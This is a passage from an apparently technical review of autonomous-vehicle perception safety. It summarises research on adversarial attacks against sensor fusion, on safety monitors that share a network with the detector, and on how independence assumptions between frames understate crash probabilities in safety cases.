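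These percentages probably overstate how many cars were missed completely. Abdelfattah and colleagues counted a car as detected only if the predicted box closely matched the true one, so a badly placed box also counted as a miss.

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, attacked six networks that combine camera and lidar by altering only the camera images. They first placed a misleading pattern on the road surface in nuScenes recordings. Average precision across all object types fell from 0.824 to 0.353 in one network and from 0.886 to 0.553 in another, but it changed by less than 2% in the remaining four, so the largest drop does not describe fusion in general. In the two vulnerable networks, changes to the background could disturb the detection of nearby objects, while the others were sensitive mainly to changes on the objects themselves.

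All six networks were vulnerable when the pattern was on the object the attacker wanted to hide. The average detection score for that object, a measure of the network's confidence, dropped from 0.728 to 0.156. For a network without lidar, it dropped from 0.955 to 0.095, so lidar helped only a little.

Networks that combine a camera with radar can depend just as unevenly on their sensors. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed one sensor at a time in recordings, then ran two open-source models for detecting objects and three for estimating distances on them. The strongest blurring of the camera image reduced the detectors' precision by about 25%. Corrupting the radar data reduced it by at most 8%, and deleting 70% of the radar points reduced it by less than 3%. Dirt on a lens can have the same effect as blur,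 which is not strictly an adversarial example because nobody adjusts it to a particular network.

If a detector works almost as well without most of its radar data, the radar was contributing little and cannot be expected to make up for a disturbed camera. The small effect of the radar attacks therefore does not show that the detector is robust. Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match a proposal. An object that the camera misses stays undetected, much as it would under a fusion rule that requires both sensors to agree.

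Lidar can also be the weak point. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that used only false lidar signals. It succeeded against all eight detection algorithms tested, including some that also used a camera. In another attack in the survey, delaying the lidar data by one frame cut a fusion detector's precision by 88.5%. A late clock inside the car could cause a similar delay without an attacker.

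### From research software to the road

None of the experiments described above targeted a commercial vehicle. The table lists the most realistic test in each of the main studies.

| Study | Sensors disturbed | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Camera and lidar | Small printed cone with real sensors; whole car only in a simulator |
| Abdelfattah and colleagues | Camera and lidar | Object inserted into recordings |
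| Cheng and colleagues | Camera | New photographs combined with recorded lidar data |
| Zhu and colleagues | Camera, lidar and radar | Real objects and a test vehicle |
| Zhou and colleagues | Camera or radar | Altered recordings |
| Li and colleagues | Camera and lidar | Figure inserted into recordings |

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025 on attacks against vehicle perception. Only six attacked the fusion stage, and most relied on recorded data or simulators.

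These attacks would probably succeed less often against commercial cars. Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the networks, which manufacturers usually keep secret. Objects made to fool one pair of networks had an average success rate of about 75% against the other pairs, and those pairs had networks in common. Attacks may also work less well on newer detectors. When Li and colleagues tried the 2021 method on newer detectors, the camera detector missed the object in 19% of trials and the fusion detector in 44%, though they caution that the conditions were not directly comparable.

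Secrecy is not a complete defence, however. Cao and colleagues point out that an attacker could buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer its software, as researchers have done with Tesla's Autopilot. Li and colleagues' attack did not require reverse-engineering, although it used up to 800 detector runs for each scene.

A printed object must also work in changing light, from changing angles and at the distance where the car must start to brake. Cheng and colleagues partly tested this by photographing people on a closed road, with and without their pattern, and substituting the pictures for the camera images in 30 recorded frames. The average detection score for the three pedestrians fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The camera stood on a tripod, and the lidar data came from the original recording, so the test did not show that the attack works against a moving car.

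A moving car also gets many chances to detect an object. If it had an independent 5% chance of detecting the object in each of 20 successive frames, it would miss the object in all of them only 36% of the time. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so detection failures across frames are dependent too. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, neither network detected the altered cone in any frame of any run.

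A commercial car may have a separate radar-based emergency braking system. Cao and colleagues argue that such systems are imperfect, and the BlueCruise crashes support that claim. Still, an extra channel that their attack did not target might have prevented some of the simulated collisions.

The published results show that some objects can defeat several sensors at once when the system runs research software. They do not include a success rate for any car on sale, and a manufacturer cannot use the lack of tests as evidence that its car would resist such objects.

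### Consistency checks between sensors

A consistency check compares results from different sensors and signals a problem if they disagree. It is a natural defence against an attack on one sensor, provided that the software evaluates each sensor's data separately before merging the results. In Cheng and colleagues' test with pedestrians, the pattern did not affect the lidar data, so a separate lidar detector might have found the people the fused network missed, and the mismatch would have revealed the problem.

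Comparing the outputs of two detectors reveals nothing wrong when an attack defeats both. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) argues that attackers might also make both detectors report the same nonexistent object. Khan and Hasan only pasted matching camera and lidar data into recordings, and did not build a device that could do this on a road.

Checking less processed data could catch more attacks. Cao and colleagues' cone was a solid object that reflected laser light, even though the lidar network did not recognise it as an obstacle. Simpler software could check only whether something solid is in the car's path, without identifying it. Changing the object's shape would probably be less effective against such software, but spray, exhaust fumes and drifting leaves would cause more false alarms.

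The car must also handle disagreement between its sensors. If it brakes hard whenever one sensor reports an obstacle and another does not, anyone who can disturb a single sensor can force it to stop in traffic. Braking gently would limit the disruption an attacker could cause, but at motorway speed it might not prevent a collision if the obstacle is real.

Researchers have recommended consistency checks more often than they have tested them. Zhou and colleagues propose them for future systems. Khan and colleagues list defences based on consistency between sensors as a research gap. Of the 48 studies they reviewed, 16 proposed a defence involving several sensors, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

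Other defences change the networks themselves, for instance by training a group of them so that attacks transfer less easily from one to another. However, Li, Zheng and colleagues' survey cites a 2022 finding that training a fusion network to resist attacks on one sensor can make it more vulnerable to attacks on a different one. Engineers who add such a defence therefore have to repeat the tests for every sensor, and for attacks on several sensors at once.

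## Safety monitors that share a network with what they monitor

A consistency check needs two channels that can each detect obstacles. A cheaper safeguard is a monitor that watches one network and raises an alarm when its output looks untrustworthy, so that the car can slow down or switch to a simpler fallback channel. In a safety argument, a developer may treat the monitor as another layer of redundancy and multiply the network's error rate by the monitor's miss rate. The result is correct only if the miss rate applies to the errors this network makes. Many monitors look for those errors using the network's own internal computations, which may be wrong for the same reason as the output.

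### What monitors read

Much of the research on monitors concerns out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the recognition of inputs that differ from the training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network has no category for dogs. The network cannot classify the dog correctly, so the best outcome is for the monitor to raise an alarm.

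In a typical perception network, most of the layers form a backbone that turns the image into a list of numbers called features. Small output layers then use the features to classify and locate objects. If x is the image and E is the backbone, the features are z = E(x). For each class k, the classification layer computes a score called a logit, which is a weighted sum of the features. It then converts the logits into confidences that add up to one.

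Monitors use several kinds of signal:

- Output confidence: the monitor raises an alarm if the highest confidence, or the highest logit, is below a threshold. Ferreira and colleagues warn that networks can be wrong with high confidence.
- Internal features: the monitor stores a summary of the features of the training images, and raises an alarm if a new image's features are too far from them.
- Separate information: the monitor runs another network on the same image, computes simple statistics such as brightness, or reads a different sensor.

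Monitors that use confidence or internal features share the backbone of the network they monitor.

### The probability of silence when the network is wrong

Let e be the probability that the network is wrong, and m the probability that the monitor stays silent given that the network is wrong. The rate of errors that get through is

e × m.

This formula is exact and needs no independence assumption, but m has to describe the network's actual errors.

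Suppose a network makes an error on one in 1,000 inputs, and its monitor misses 5% of the unusual images in a benchmark. A developer who uses 5% as m will calculate a residual error rate of 10⁻³ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the monitor actually misses 60% of the network's errors, the true rate is 10⁻³ × 0.6 = 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is 12 times the estimate.

A monitor can miss few of a network's errors on unusual inputs and still miss most of its errors overall. Suppose 40% of the network's errors occur on unusual inputs, and the monitor misses 5% of these. The other 60% occur on inputs that look ordinary, where the monitor raises an alarm 5% of the time whether the network is right or wrong, so it misses 95% of those errors. It then misses 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 59% of all errors.

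Statistical independence has a different role here than it does between two detectors. A good monitor's alarms depend strongly on the network's errors. If they were independent of the errors, the monitor would be useless, because it would raise alarms as often when the network is right as when it is wrong.

Benchmarks of unusual images are popular partly because such images are easy to collect, whereas network errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that m, the fraction of the network's errors that the monitor misses, is below 5%, a developer needs to test the monitor on about 59 errors and find that it catches them all. If the network errs once in 1,000 inputs, finding 59 errors takes about 59,000 labelled inputs.

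### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. A network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one. Whether an input counts as unusual depends on the training data, but whether it causes an error also depends on the particular network.

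One image classifier was right on 93.7% of the original test photographs and on 80.4% of them at twice the brightness. A monitor that rejected every brightened photograph would discard about four right answers for each wrong one.

Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They simulated one using the known labels of 27 test collections, which contained objects from new classes, altered images or adversarial examples, and applied it to two types of network. A network is always wrong about a new class, so the perfect detector catches all of those errors. But in most of the tests with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors because they occurred on ordinary images. It missed a larger share in the tests with altered images and adversarial examples.

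The share of errors that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector misses depends on how many of the test images show new classes. Suppose a classifier is right on 93.7% of ordinary images. If half of the test images show new classes, a perfect OOD detector misses 6% of the classifier's errors. If only one image in 100 does, the detector misses 86% of them. A test set with many images of new classes can therefore make OOD detection look much more useful than it would be on a road where objects from new classes are rare.

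Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, which ranked differently for detecting unusual inputs than for detecting errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and raises an alarm when new features fall outside them. It caught the largest share of errors, but not of unusual inputs. In a separate test with a simplified version of this monitor, building the boxes without the training images that the network misclassified raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%.

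In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) illustrate the difference with a system that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the system's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. The system may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers set up the training. An alarm for unusual images is little help in that last case, because the sign is not unusual.

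### How a shared backbone hides what is new

If the backbone computes the same features for two images, a monitor that reads only those features gives the same output for both. Suppose image x shows a clear road and image x′ shows the same road with an unfamiliar object on it. If their features are identical, the detector reports a clear road in both cases, and if the monitor raises no alarm for x, it raises none for x′. Any threshold that makes the monitor flag x′ also makes it flag x. Real features rarely match exactly, but a difference smaller than the normal variation between images is almost as hard to detect.

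van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, call this effect feature collapse. They studied classifiers that become less certain as an image's features move further from those of the training images. After training on the CIFAR10 photographs of animals and machines, the classifiers had to tell such photographs apart from pictures of house numbers. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unusual image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

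One method scored 0.498, no better than chance, although it classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the backbone keeps the information a monitor needs. van Amersfoort and colleagues then constrained the backbone so that, approximately,

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

for some positive constants a and b. The lower limit keeps different images from collapsing onto the same features, and the upper limit keeps small changes in the image from causing large jumps. With this constraint the score rose to 0.959. A related method improved from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained networks also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain.

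Training can discard whatever all the training images have in common. A network that learns to classify tissue scans doesn't need to represent that an image is a tissue scan, because this never helps distinguish the classes. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove that such information disappears completely under idealised training, which compresses the image as far as the task allows. Real training compresses less, so they also tested networks on specialised collections such as medical and satellite images.

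Adding a separate pretrained network, with no further training on the specialised images, made images from a foreign domain much easier to recognise. When the rate of one type of error (misses or false alarms) was fixed at 5%, one monitor's rate of the other type fell from 25.8% to 2.5%. For new classes within the same domain, however, that monitor's rate stayed at about 64%, and no monitor tested got below about 60%. An unfamiliar vehicle on an ordinary street is more like a new class within the same domain than an image from a foreign domain, such as a house number among animal photographs.

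In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that monitors that read logits work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. In one of their experiments, images of known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images of new classes activated six. In another test, they examined the image with the lowest maximum logit. Missing features that normally indicate the presence of an object accounted for about 83% of the drop in its logit compared with the average for known objects.

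By this account, familiar objects can keep the monitor from flagging an unfamiliar one. A street full of ordinary cars activates many familiar features, so the monitor may not raise an alarm even if something strange is lying between the cars. Dietterich and Guyer suggest detecting the objects first and then scoring each one separately. This can help if the detector finds the strange object and mislabels it, but not if the detector misses the object, because it is then never scored.

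The hypothesis also predicts false alarms when something hides a familiar object. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling known from new classes fell from 0.67 to 0.54. New objects that closely resemble known ones cause missed detections instead, because they activate the familiar features. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this the "familiarity trap", in which the network mistakes the new category for a known one with high confidence.

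Training on more varied data can reduce these problems without a second backbone. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten classes and another on the same ten plus 80 more. The additional classes raised the AUROC for detecting entirely new classes from 0.757 to 0.886.

### The case for sharing

A monitor that reuses the backbone adds little computation. The constrained network of van Amersfoort and colleagues estimates its own uncertainty and runs only 3% slower than an ordinary network. A monitor with its own large network has to process every image a second time, and a car has little time to do this.

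Sharing a network also gives the monitor access to the signals that produce the detector's errors. A separate model can identify a difficult scene, but it cannot determine how this detector is handling it.

Combining the two sources may work better than using either alone. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents a monitor that predicts whether the detector YOLOv8 has missed a person. The monitor reads YOLOv8's internal features together with those of DINO, a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data for general use). It learns to convert each set of features into a compact vector, so that the two vectors point in similar directions when YOLOv8 has found everyone and diverge when it has missed someone. The monitor raises an alarm when the angle between them is large.

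YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 everyday photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues set the monitor's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, and in the photographs the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 had found 84.5% of the people. With a monitor that used only DINO's features, that figure was 69.1%, so the detector's own features helped.

The full monitor predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.525 to 0.543 for three OOD methods that used YOLOv8's features. However, Zimmermann and colleagues trained their monitor on examples of both success and failure but gave the OOD methods only examples of success, so this comparison does not show that a shared backbone contains no useful signal. The benefit of adding DINO remains uncertain because they did not test a monitor trained on the same examples with only YOLOv8's features.

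The improvement was also smaller in unfamiliar conditions. On photographs taken in rain, snow or fog, the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. It reduced the share missed by 16%, compared with 57% on the everyday photographs.

### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three monitors that read different information. They monitor a detector that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft and was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the operational design domain. The second checks four simple image properties, including brightness and saturation. The third draws boxes around features from the detector's last layer before the output. The percentages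 in the last two columns are derived from the paper's results.

| Monitor | Images with an error that gets through | Silent when the detector is wrong | Alarm when the detector is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | – | – |
| Aircraft position and angles | 15.6% | 77% | 20% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 80% | 19% |
| Detector's features | 16.2% | 80% | 8% |
| All three | 10.5% | 52% | 39% |

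A monitor that rejected one image in five at random would miss 80% of the errors and reject 20% of the correct outputs. The monitors that used the aircraft's position and the image properties did hardly better. The monitor that used the detector's features caught about as many errors with less than half as many false alarms, which supports the case for sharing the detector's network.

Dario and colleagues then added noise, blur, fog and other disturbances to the images. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor that used the detector's features missed errors on 76.9% of the images. It raised an alarm for only 6% of the wrong outputs but 46% of the correct ones, which is worse than chance. One possible reason is that the monitor checks the features of each runway the detector reports, so it has nothing to check if the noise makes the detector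 report no runways.

The monitor for image properties let no errors through under this noise, but only because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and then checking the detector's features on the rest. They conclude that monitors like these still reject too many correct outputs to be used in safety-critical systems.

### When a better driver makes the monitor worse

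A monitor can become less effective even if it shares no network or sensor with the system it watches. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this in the driving simulator CARLA. A neural network controller drove the car. The monitor used no machine learning. It measured the distance and relative speed of obstacles with a lidar, which the controller did not use, and braked if a collision was imminent.

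Terrosi and colleagues saved the controller at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. They recorded every drive without the monitor, then repeated it with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented, which corresponds to 1 − m. The table compares the second and fifth versions of the controller.

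| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second version | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Ordinary | Fifth version | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second version | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth version | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the fifth version of the controller crashed 26% less often than the second when it drove alone, but 18% more often with the monitor. In ordinary traffic, crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.38 to about 0.17 per kilometre, while those it could not prevent rose from 0.120 to 0.125. The controller had learned to avoid mainly the situations in which the monitor would have prevented a crash anyway.

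An engineer who measured the coverage with the second version and assumed it still held for the fifth would predict 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic conditions. The measured rate was 0.174, so the prediction would be 39% too low.

These controllers crashed far more often than would be allowed for any car on the road. The experiment followed only one course of training and left out crashes that a monitor might cause by braking needlessly. Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to apply to real vehicles, and they leave open how common the effect is. But the result shows that coverage measured with one version of a controller may not hold for the next.

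They conclude that engineers must test the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned component. This removes much of the saving that made separate testing attractive. Retraining a shared backbone also changes the features the monitor uses, so engineers may have to refit the monitor before measuring its coverage again.

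## Proofs by component that treat perception errors as separate random events

Engineers would rather prove properties of each component and combine the results than retest the whole vehicle after every change. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers write down what each component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. If one component's guarantee satisfies the next component's assumption, they can chain the two.

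For a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, a chain might look like this:

1. The detector reports every stopped vehicle within 35 metres.
2. If the detector reports a stopped vehicle within 35 metres, the planning software requests braking at 2 m/s².
3. If the planning software requests braking at 2 m/s², the brakes deliver it.

Braking at this rate takes about 31 metres, so the car stops about 4 metres short of the vehicle.

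A learned detector cannot meet the first guarantee every time, so its developers can offer only a rate, such as a 10% chance of missing the vehicle in any one frame (a single image or scan). At ten frames per second, one missed frame delays braking by about a metre of travel, which is harmless, but a full second of misses delays it by 11 metres. Someone therefore has to convert the rate per frame into a probability for a whole sequence of frames, usually by assuming that the frames are independent.

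### A table of error rates in place of the network

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line, and a controller steers based on those estimates. The system is a closed loop because each estimate affects how the aircraft moves, and therefore what the camera sees next.

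The network and the possible images are too complex to model directly, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced both with a table. They divided the heading into three ranges and the distance into five, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known answers, and counted the errors. The table shows the result for the heading.

| True heading | Estimated as left | Estimated as straight | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|
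| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They put these rates into a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. At each time step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the true heading, applies the controller's response and moves the aircraft. Software then calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

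Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of input images stays fixed over time and that the test images are "independently drawn samples from this fixed underlying distribution". The Markov chain also requires independence between time steps. If s is the true state at time t and α(s, e) is the table's probability of estimate e in that state, then

P(estimate e at time t | state s, all earlier states and estimates) = α(s, e).

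The analysis assumes that once the true position and heading are known, earlier errors do not change the probability of an error now. A long shadow across the taxiway would break this assumption, because it could mislead the network in one image after another. Păsăreanu and colleagues call relaxing their assumptions a challenging but important task for future research.

To simplify the model, Păsăreanu and colleagues also draw the distance error and the heading error independently. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line but heading left. The controller will turn it further left, beyond the limit, if TaxiNet places it to the right of the line and estimates that it is heading straight. The first error has probability 0.148 and the second 0.043, so the model gives a probability of 0.0064 that both occur. If the same poor images cause both errors, the true probability could be as high as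 0.043, almost seven times the model's value. They note that a joint table for the two outputs would be more precise.

The system can also use a monitor that rejects suspicious images and takes new ones. It rejects 17.9% of images, and the model allows ten attempts before the system gives up. If the attempts were independent, all ten would fail with probability 0.179¹⁰, about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But successive images are not independent. If the monitor rejects every image of 1% of scenes, the system gives up in at least 1% of cases.

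Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of test images. These intervals reflect uncertainty about the rates in the table, but they do not correct for dependence between time steps, because the calculation uses the same Markov chain.

### Misses that last

Suppose a detector misses 10% of objects in each frame, and that five misses in a row cause a crash. If the frames are independent, the probability of missing an object in five given frames is

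0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵.

Now suppose that the detector misses 2% of objects in every frame, perhaps because of their colour or shape, and misses each of the others in about 8.2% of frames at random. The overall rate is still 10% per frame, but the probability of five misses in a row is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082⁵ ≈ 0.02,

about 2,000 times higher. A test that reports only the rate per frame cannot distinguish the two detectors. This is the same effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for program versions, with successive frames in place of versions and objects in place of inputs.

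Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, write that real detections at nearby time steps "are highly correlated". In their example from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a lidar detector loses a vehicle for three time steps and then detects it again. They attribute the gap to the vehicle's distance and black surfaces.

Such a gap can cause errors in the car's tracker, the software that follows objects over time and estimates whether each one still exists. Suppose the tracker puts the probability that a vehicle is there at 99.9%, and the detector misses 5% of vehicles per frame. After three misses, a tracker that treats them as independent lowers its estimate to 11%. In Motro and Ghosh's model of lasting misses, the estimate falls only to 87.5%. The independence assumption can therefore cause the car to discard a real vehicle, as well as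 make a safety calculation too optimistic. Modeling misses as lasting improved tracking with all three detectors they tried.

The length of the gaps between detections also affects the risk of collision. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations of a car following another vehicle. The share of drives without a collision rose with the detection rate only up to about 75%. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

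### A safety case for a stopped car

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) sets out a safety case that connects a detector's error rate to the probability of a crash. In its worked example, a car with a lidar detector running at ten frames per second approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h.

From physics and simulation, they found that an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can cause a crash in the worst case. The tracker remembers a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The longest approach lasts 55 frames. If the detector misses the vehicle with probability p in each frame, independently, the probability of 14 or more misses is

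P = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55.

The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary KITTI frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues used miss rates of 6.7% and 11.0%. With these rates, the formula gives about 10⁻⁵ for ordinary scenes and 2 × 10⁻³ for crowded ones. Weighting these results by how common each kind of scene is gives about 10⁻⁴ per approach.

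Salay and colleagues consider independence appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car in one frame will probably miss it in all the following frames. They suggest separate formulas for the two groups. If 1% of stopped cars go undetected in every frame, at least 1% of approaches contain 14 misses, which is 100 times the calculated figure. The measured miss rate of 5.2% is easily high enough to include these misses.

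Dependence between frames also weakens the evidence for the miss rate. Suppose the 1,479 frames showed only 74 different cars, with 20 nearly identical frames of each. The data would then provide about as much information as 74 independent frames, and the allowance for sampling error would raise the rate from 6.7% to about 12%. Even if the frames in an actual approach were independent, the formula would give about 4 × 10⁻³ for ordinary scenes, several hundred times the original result.

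### When one event breaks several assumptions

Salay and colleagues' claim about the detector holds only if all the other components work as designed. They name slippery roads and faulty brakes as other possible causes of the same crash and leave these to the safety case for the whole vehicle.

This division can leave a gap. Suppose one team calculates how often the detector fails while the brakes work, and another calculates how often the brakes fail while the detector works. Neither figure includes the cases in which both fail. If the failures are independent and each has probability 10⁻⁴, the omitted probability is only 10⁻⁸. But if the two components always fail together, on the same icy nights, both teams calculate zero risk when the true probability of failure is 10⁻⁴. The gap closes if the second team counts all brake failures, whether or not the detector works, because the sum of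 the two figures is then an upper bound on the probability of failure, however the failures are related.

On ice, the car can also crash without any faulty component. At a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car can brake at only about 1 m/s², so it needs 63 metres to stop from 40 km/h. Even if the detector in the chain above meets its 35-metre guarantee exactly, the car will still hit the stopped vehicle at about 27 km/h.

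Snow that makes the road slippery can also delay detection. The car in Salay and colleagues' example can brake at up to 2.86 m/s² in an emergency. On a dry road it can therefore stop in 22 metres, so it avoids a crash even if it detects the other vehicle only 25 metres away. It also avoids a crash on ice if it detects the vehicle at 65 metres. But on ice with detection at 25 metres, it crashes at 31 km/h. An engineer who studies late detection only on dry roads and ice only with early detection will miss this crash.

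Salay and colleagues recognise part of the problem. Like Werling and colleagues, they allow for dependence between poor visibility and slippery roads. Their method uses the probability of poor visibility given the driving situation, but someone still has to include the slippery road in that situation and recalculate how many misses the car can tolerate in it.

### Error models with memory

One way to relax the independence assumption is to let the probability of a miss depend on the previous frame. Let p be the miss rate per frame and q the probability of another miss immediately after a miss. If only the previous frame matters, the probability that five given consecutive frames are all misses is pq⁴. The table shows the results for p = 10%.

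| Probability of another miss, q | Average length of a run of misses | Five misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1.1 frames | 0.001% |
| 50% | 2 frames | 0.6% |
| 90% | 10 frames | 6.6% |

Motro and Ghosh's tracker similarly gives each object a hidden state, detectable or not, that tends to persist from one step to the next.

Modelling dependence only between consecutive frames may not be enough. For the detector that misses the same 2% of objects in every frame, q is about 27%. An engineer who measured q correctly from pairs of frames would calculate a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for five misses in a row. That is 50 times the figure for independent frames but still 40 times too low, because the model does not distinguish objects that are permanently hard to detect from those missed by chance.

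Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, mention richer models that learn from recorded data how errors are correlated over time. Some use hidden states and others use neural networks with memory. All need labelled sequences, while a table of error rates needs only separate images.

Nascimento and colleagues inserted errors directly into the information that a simulated car's control software receives. They ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with inserted errors. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors in direction all significantly increased the odds of a collision. Such tests show which errors the control software cannot handle, but not how often those errors occur or how long they last on the road.

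### Separate tables for different conditions

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) returned to TaxiNet in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* and made separate tables for bright and dark images. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far or turn too much within 40 time steps, assuming it probably started on the centre line and pointing straight.

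| Light during the 40 steps | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn again at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single table for all images, as if the light could change at random from one step to the next. For a run in the dark, it gives little more than half the true probability in the model. The average over many runs is less affected. The network's accuracies imply that about 57% of the images are dark, so if the light stayed constant within each run, the average would be about 33%. This is close to the single table's figure because errors are so common in this example. When a failure requires many rare errors in a row, the single table can also make the average far too low.

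Watson and colleagues still draw errors independently within each lighting condition, so their model does not capture a shadow that misleads the network for several seconds. Engineers need not define the groups of conditions by hand. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) use software to learn them from labelled data on weather, time of day, type of scene and image quality, then estimate an error rate for each group.

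If the order of bright and dark periods is unknown, Watson and colleagues can still bound the probability of an error. For k periods of 20 steps and a sufficiently safe starting position, the bound is

1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ.

The bound reaches 84% after five periods, which is too high to support a safety claim. Watson and colleagues warn that it is not tight and that their simplified models exaggerate the error probabilities.

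### Rates per encounter

Engineers can avoid the question of dependence between frames by counting whole encounters, as Werling and colleagues do for a vehicle that blocks the lane.

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, use a model of this kind. Whenever a hazard requires braking, the perception system either detects it at once or overlooks it for a random time that averages 0.8 seconds for fast driving between intersections. The driving software can have a higher failure rate after a late detection, so the model also includes a dependence between the two components.

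In one set of experiments, Popov and colleagues varied the driving software's failure rate after late detection from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. The accident probability hardly changed, because the perception system overlooked at most one hazard in 10,000. If the software fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ after timely detection and 10⁻³ after late detection, late detections raise the overall failure rate by only about 1%. They would roughly double it if the perception system overlooked one hazard in 100. Popov and colleagues say that even a 10⁻³ probability of overlooking a hazard is probably very optimistic, so the dependence between late detection and software failure may matter more in real systems.

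Counting encounters takes much more data than counting frames. About 1,000 independent frames are enough to measure a 10% miss rate to within two percentage points, and assuming independence then gives a probability of 10⁻⁵ for five misses in a row. Showing directly, at 95% confidence, that this probability is no higher than 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 encounters without such a run. The encounters must also be independent of one another, which is doubtful if many of them take place on the same snowy evening.

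### Worst-case error bounds

Another repair is to replace the error rate with a limit on the size of the error. Peper and colleagues describe perception contracts, which bound the perception error tightly enough to prove the whole system safe. For example, a contract might require every position estimate to be within half a metre of the truth. As long as the bound holds, dependence between frames does not matter, because the proof covers every sequence of errors within the bound, including a constant error in one direction.

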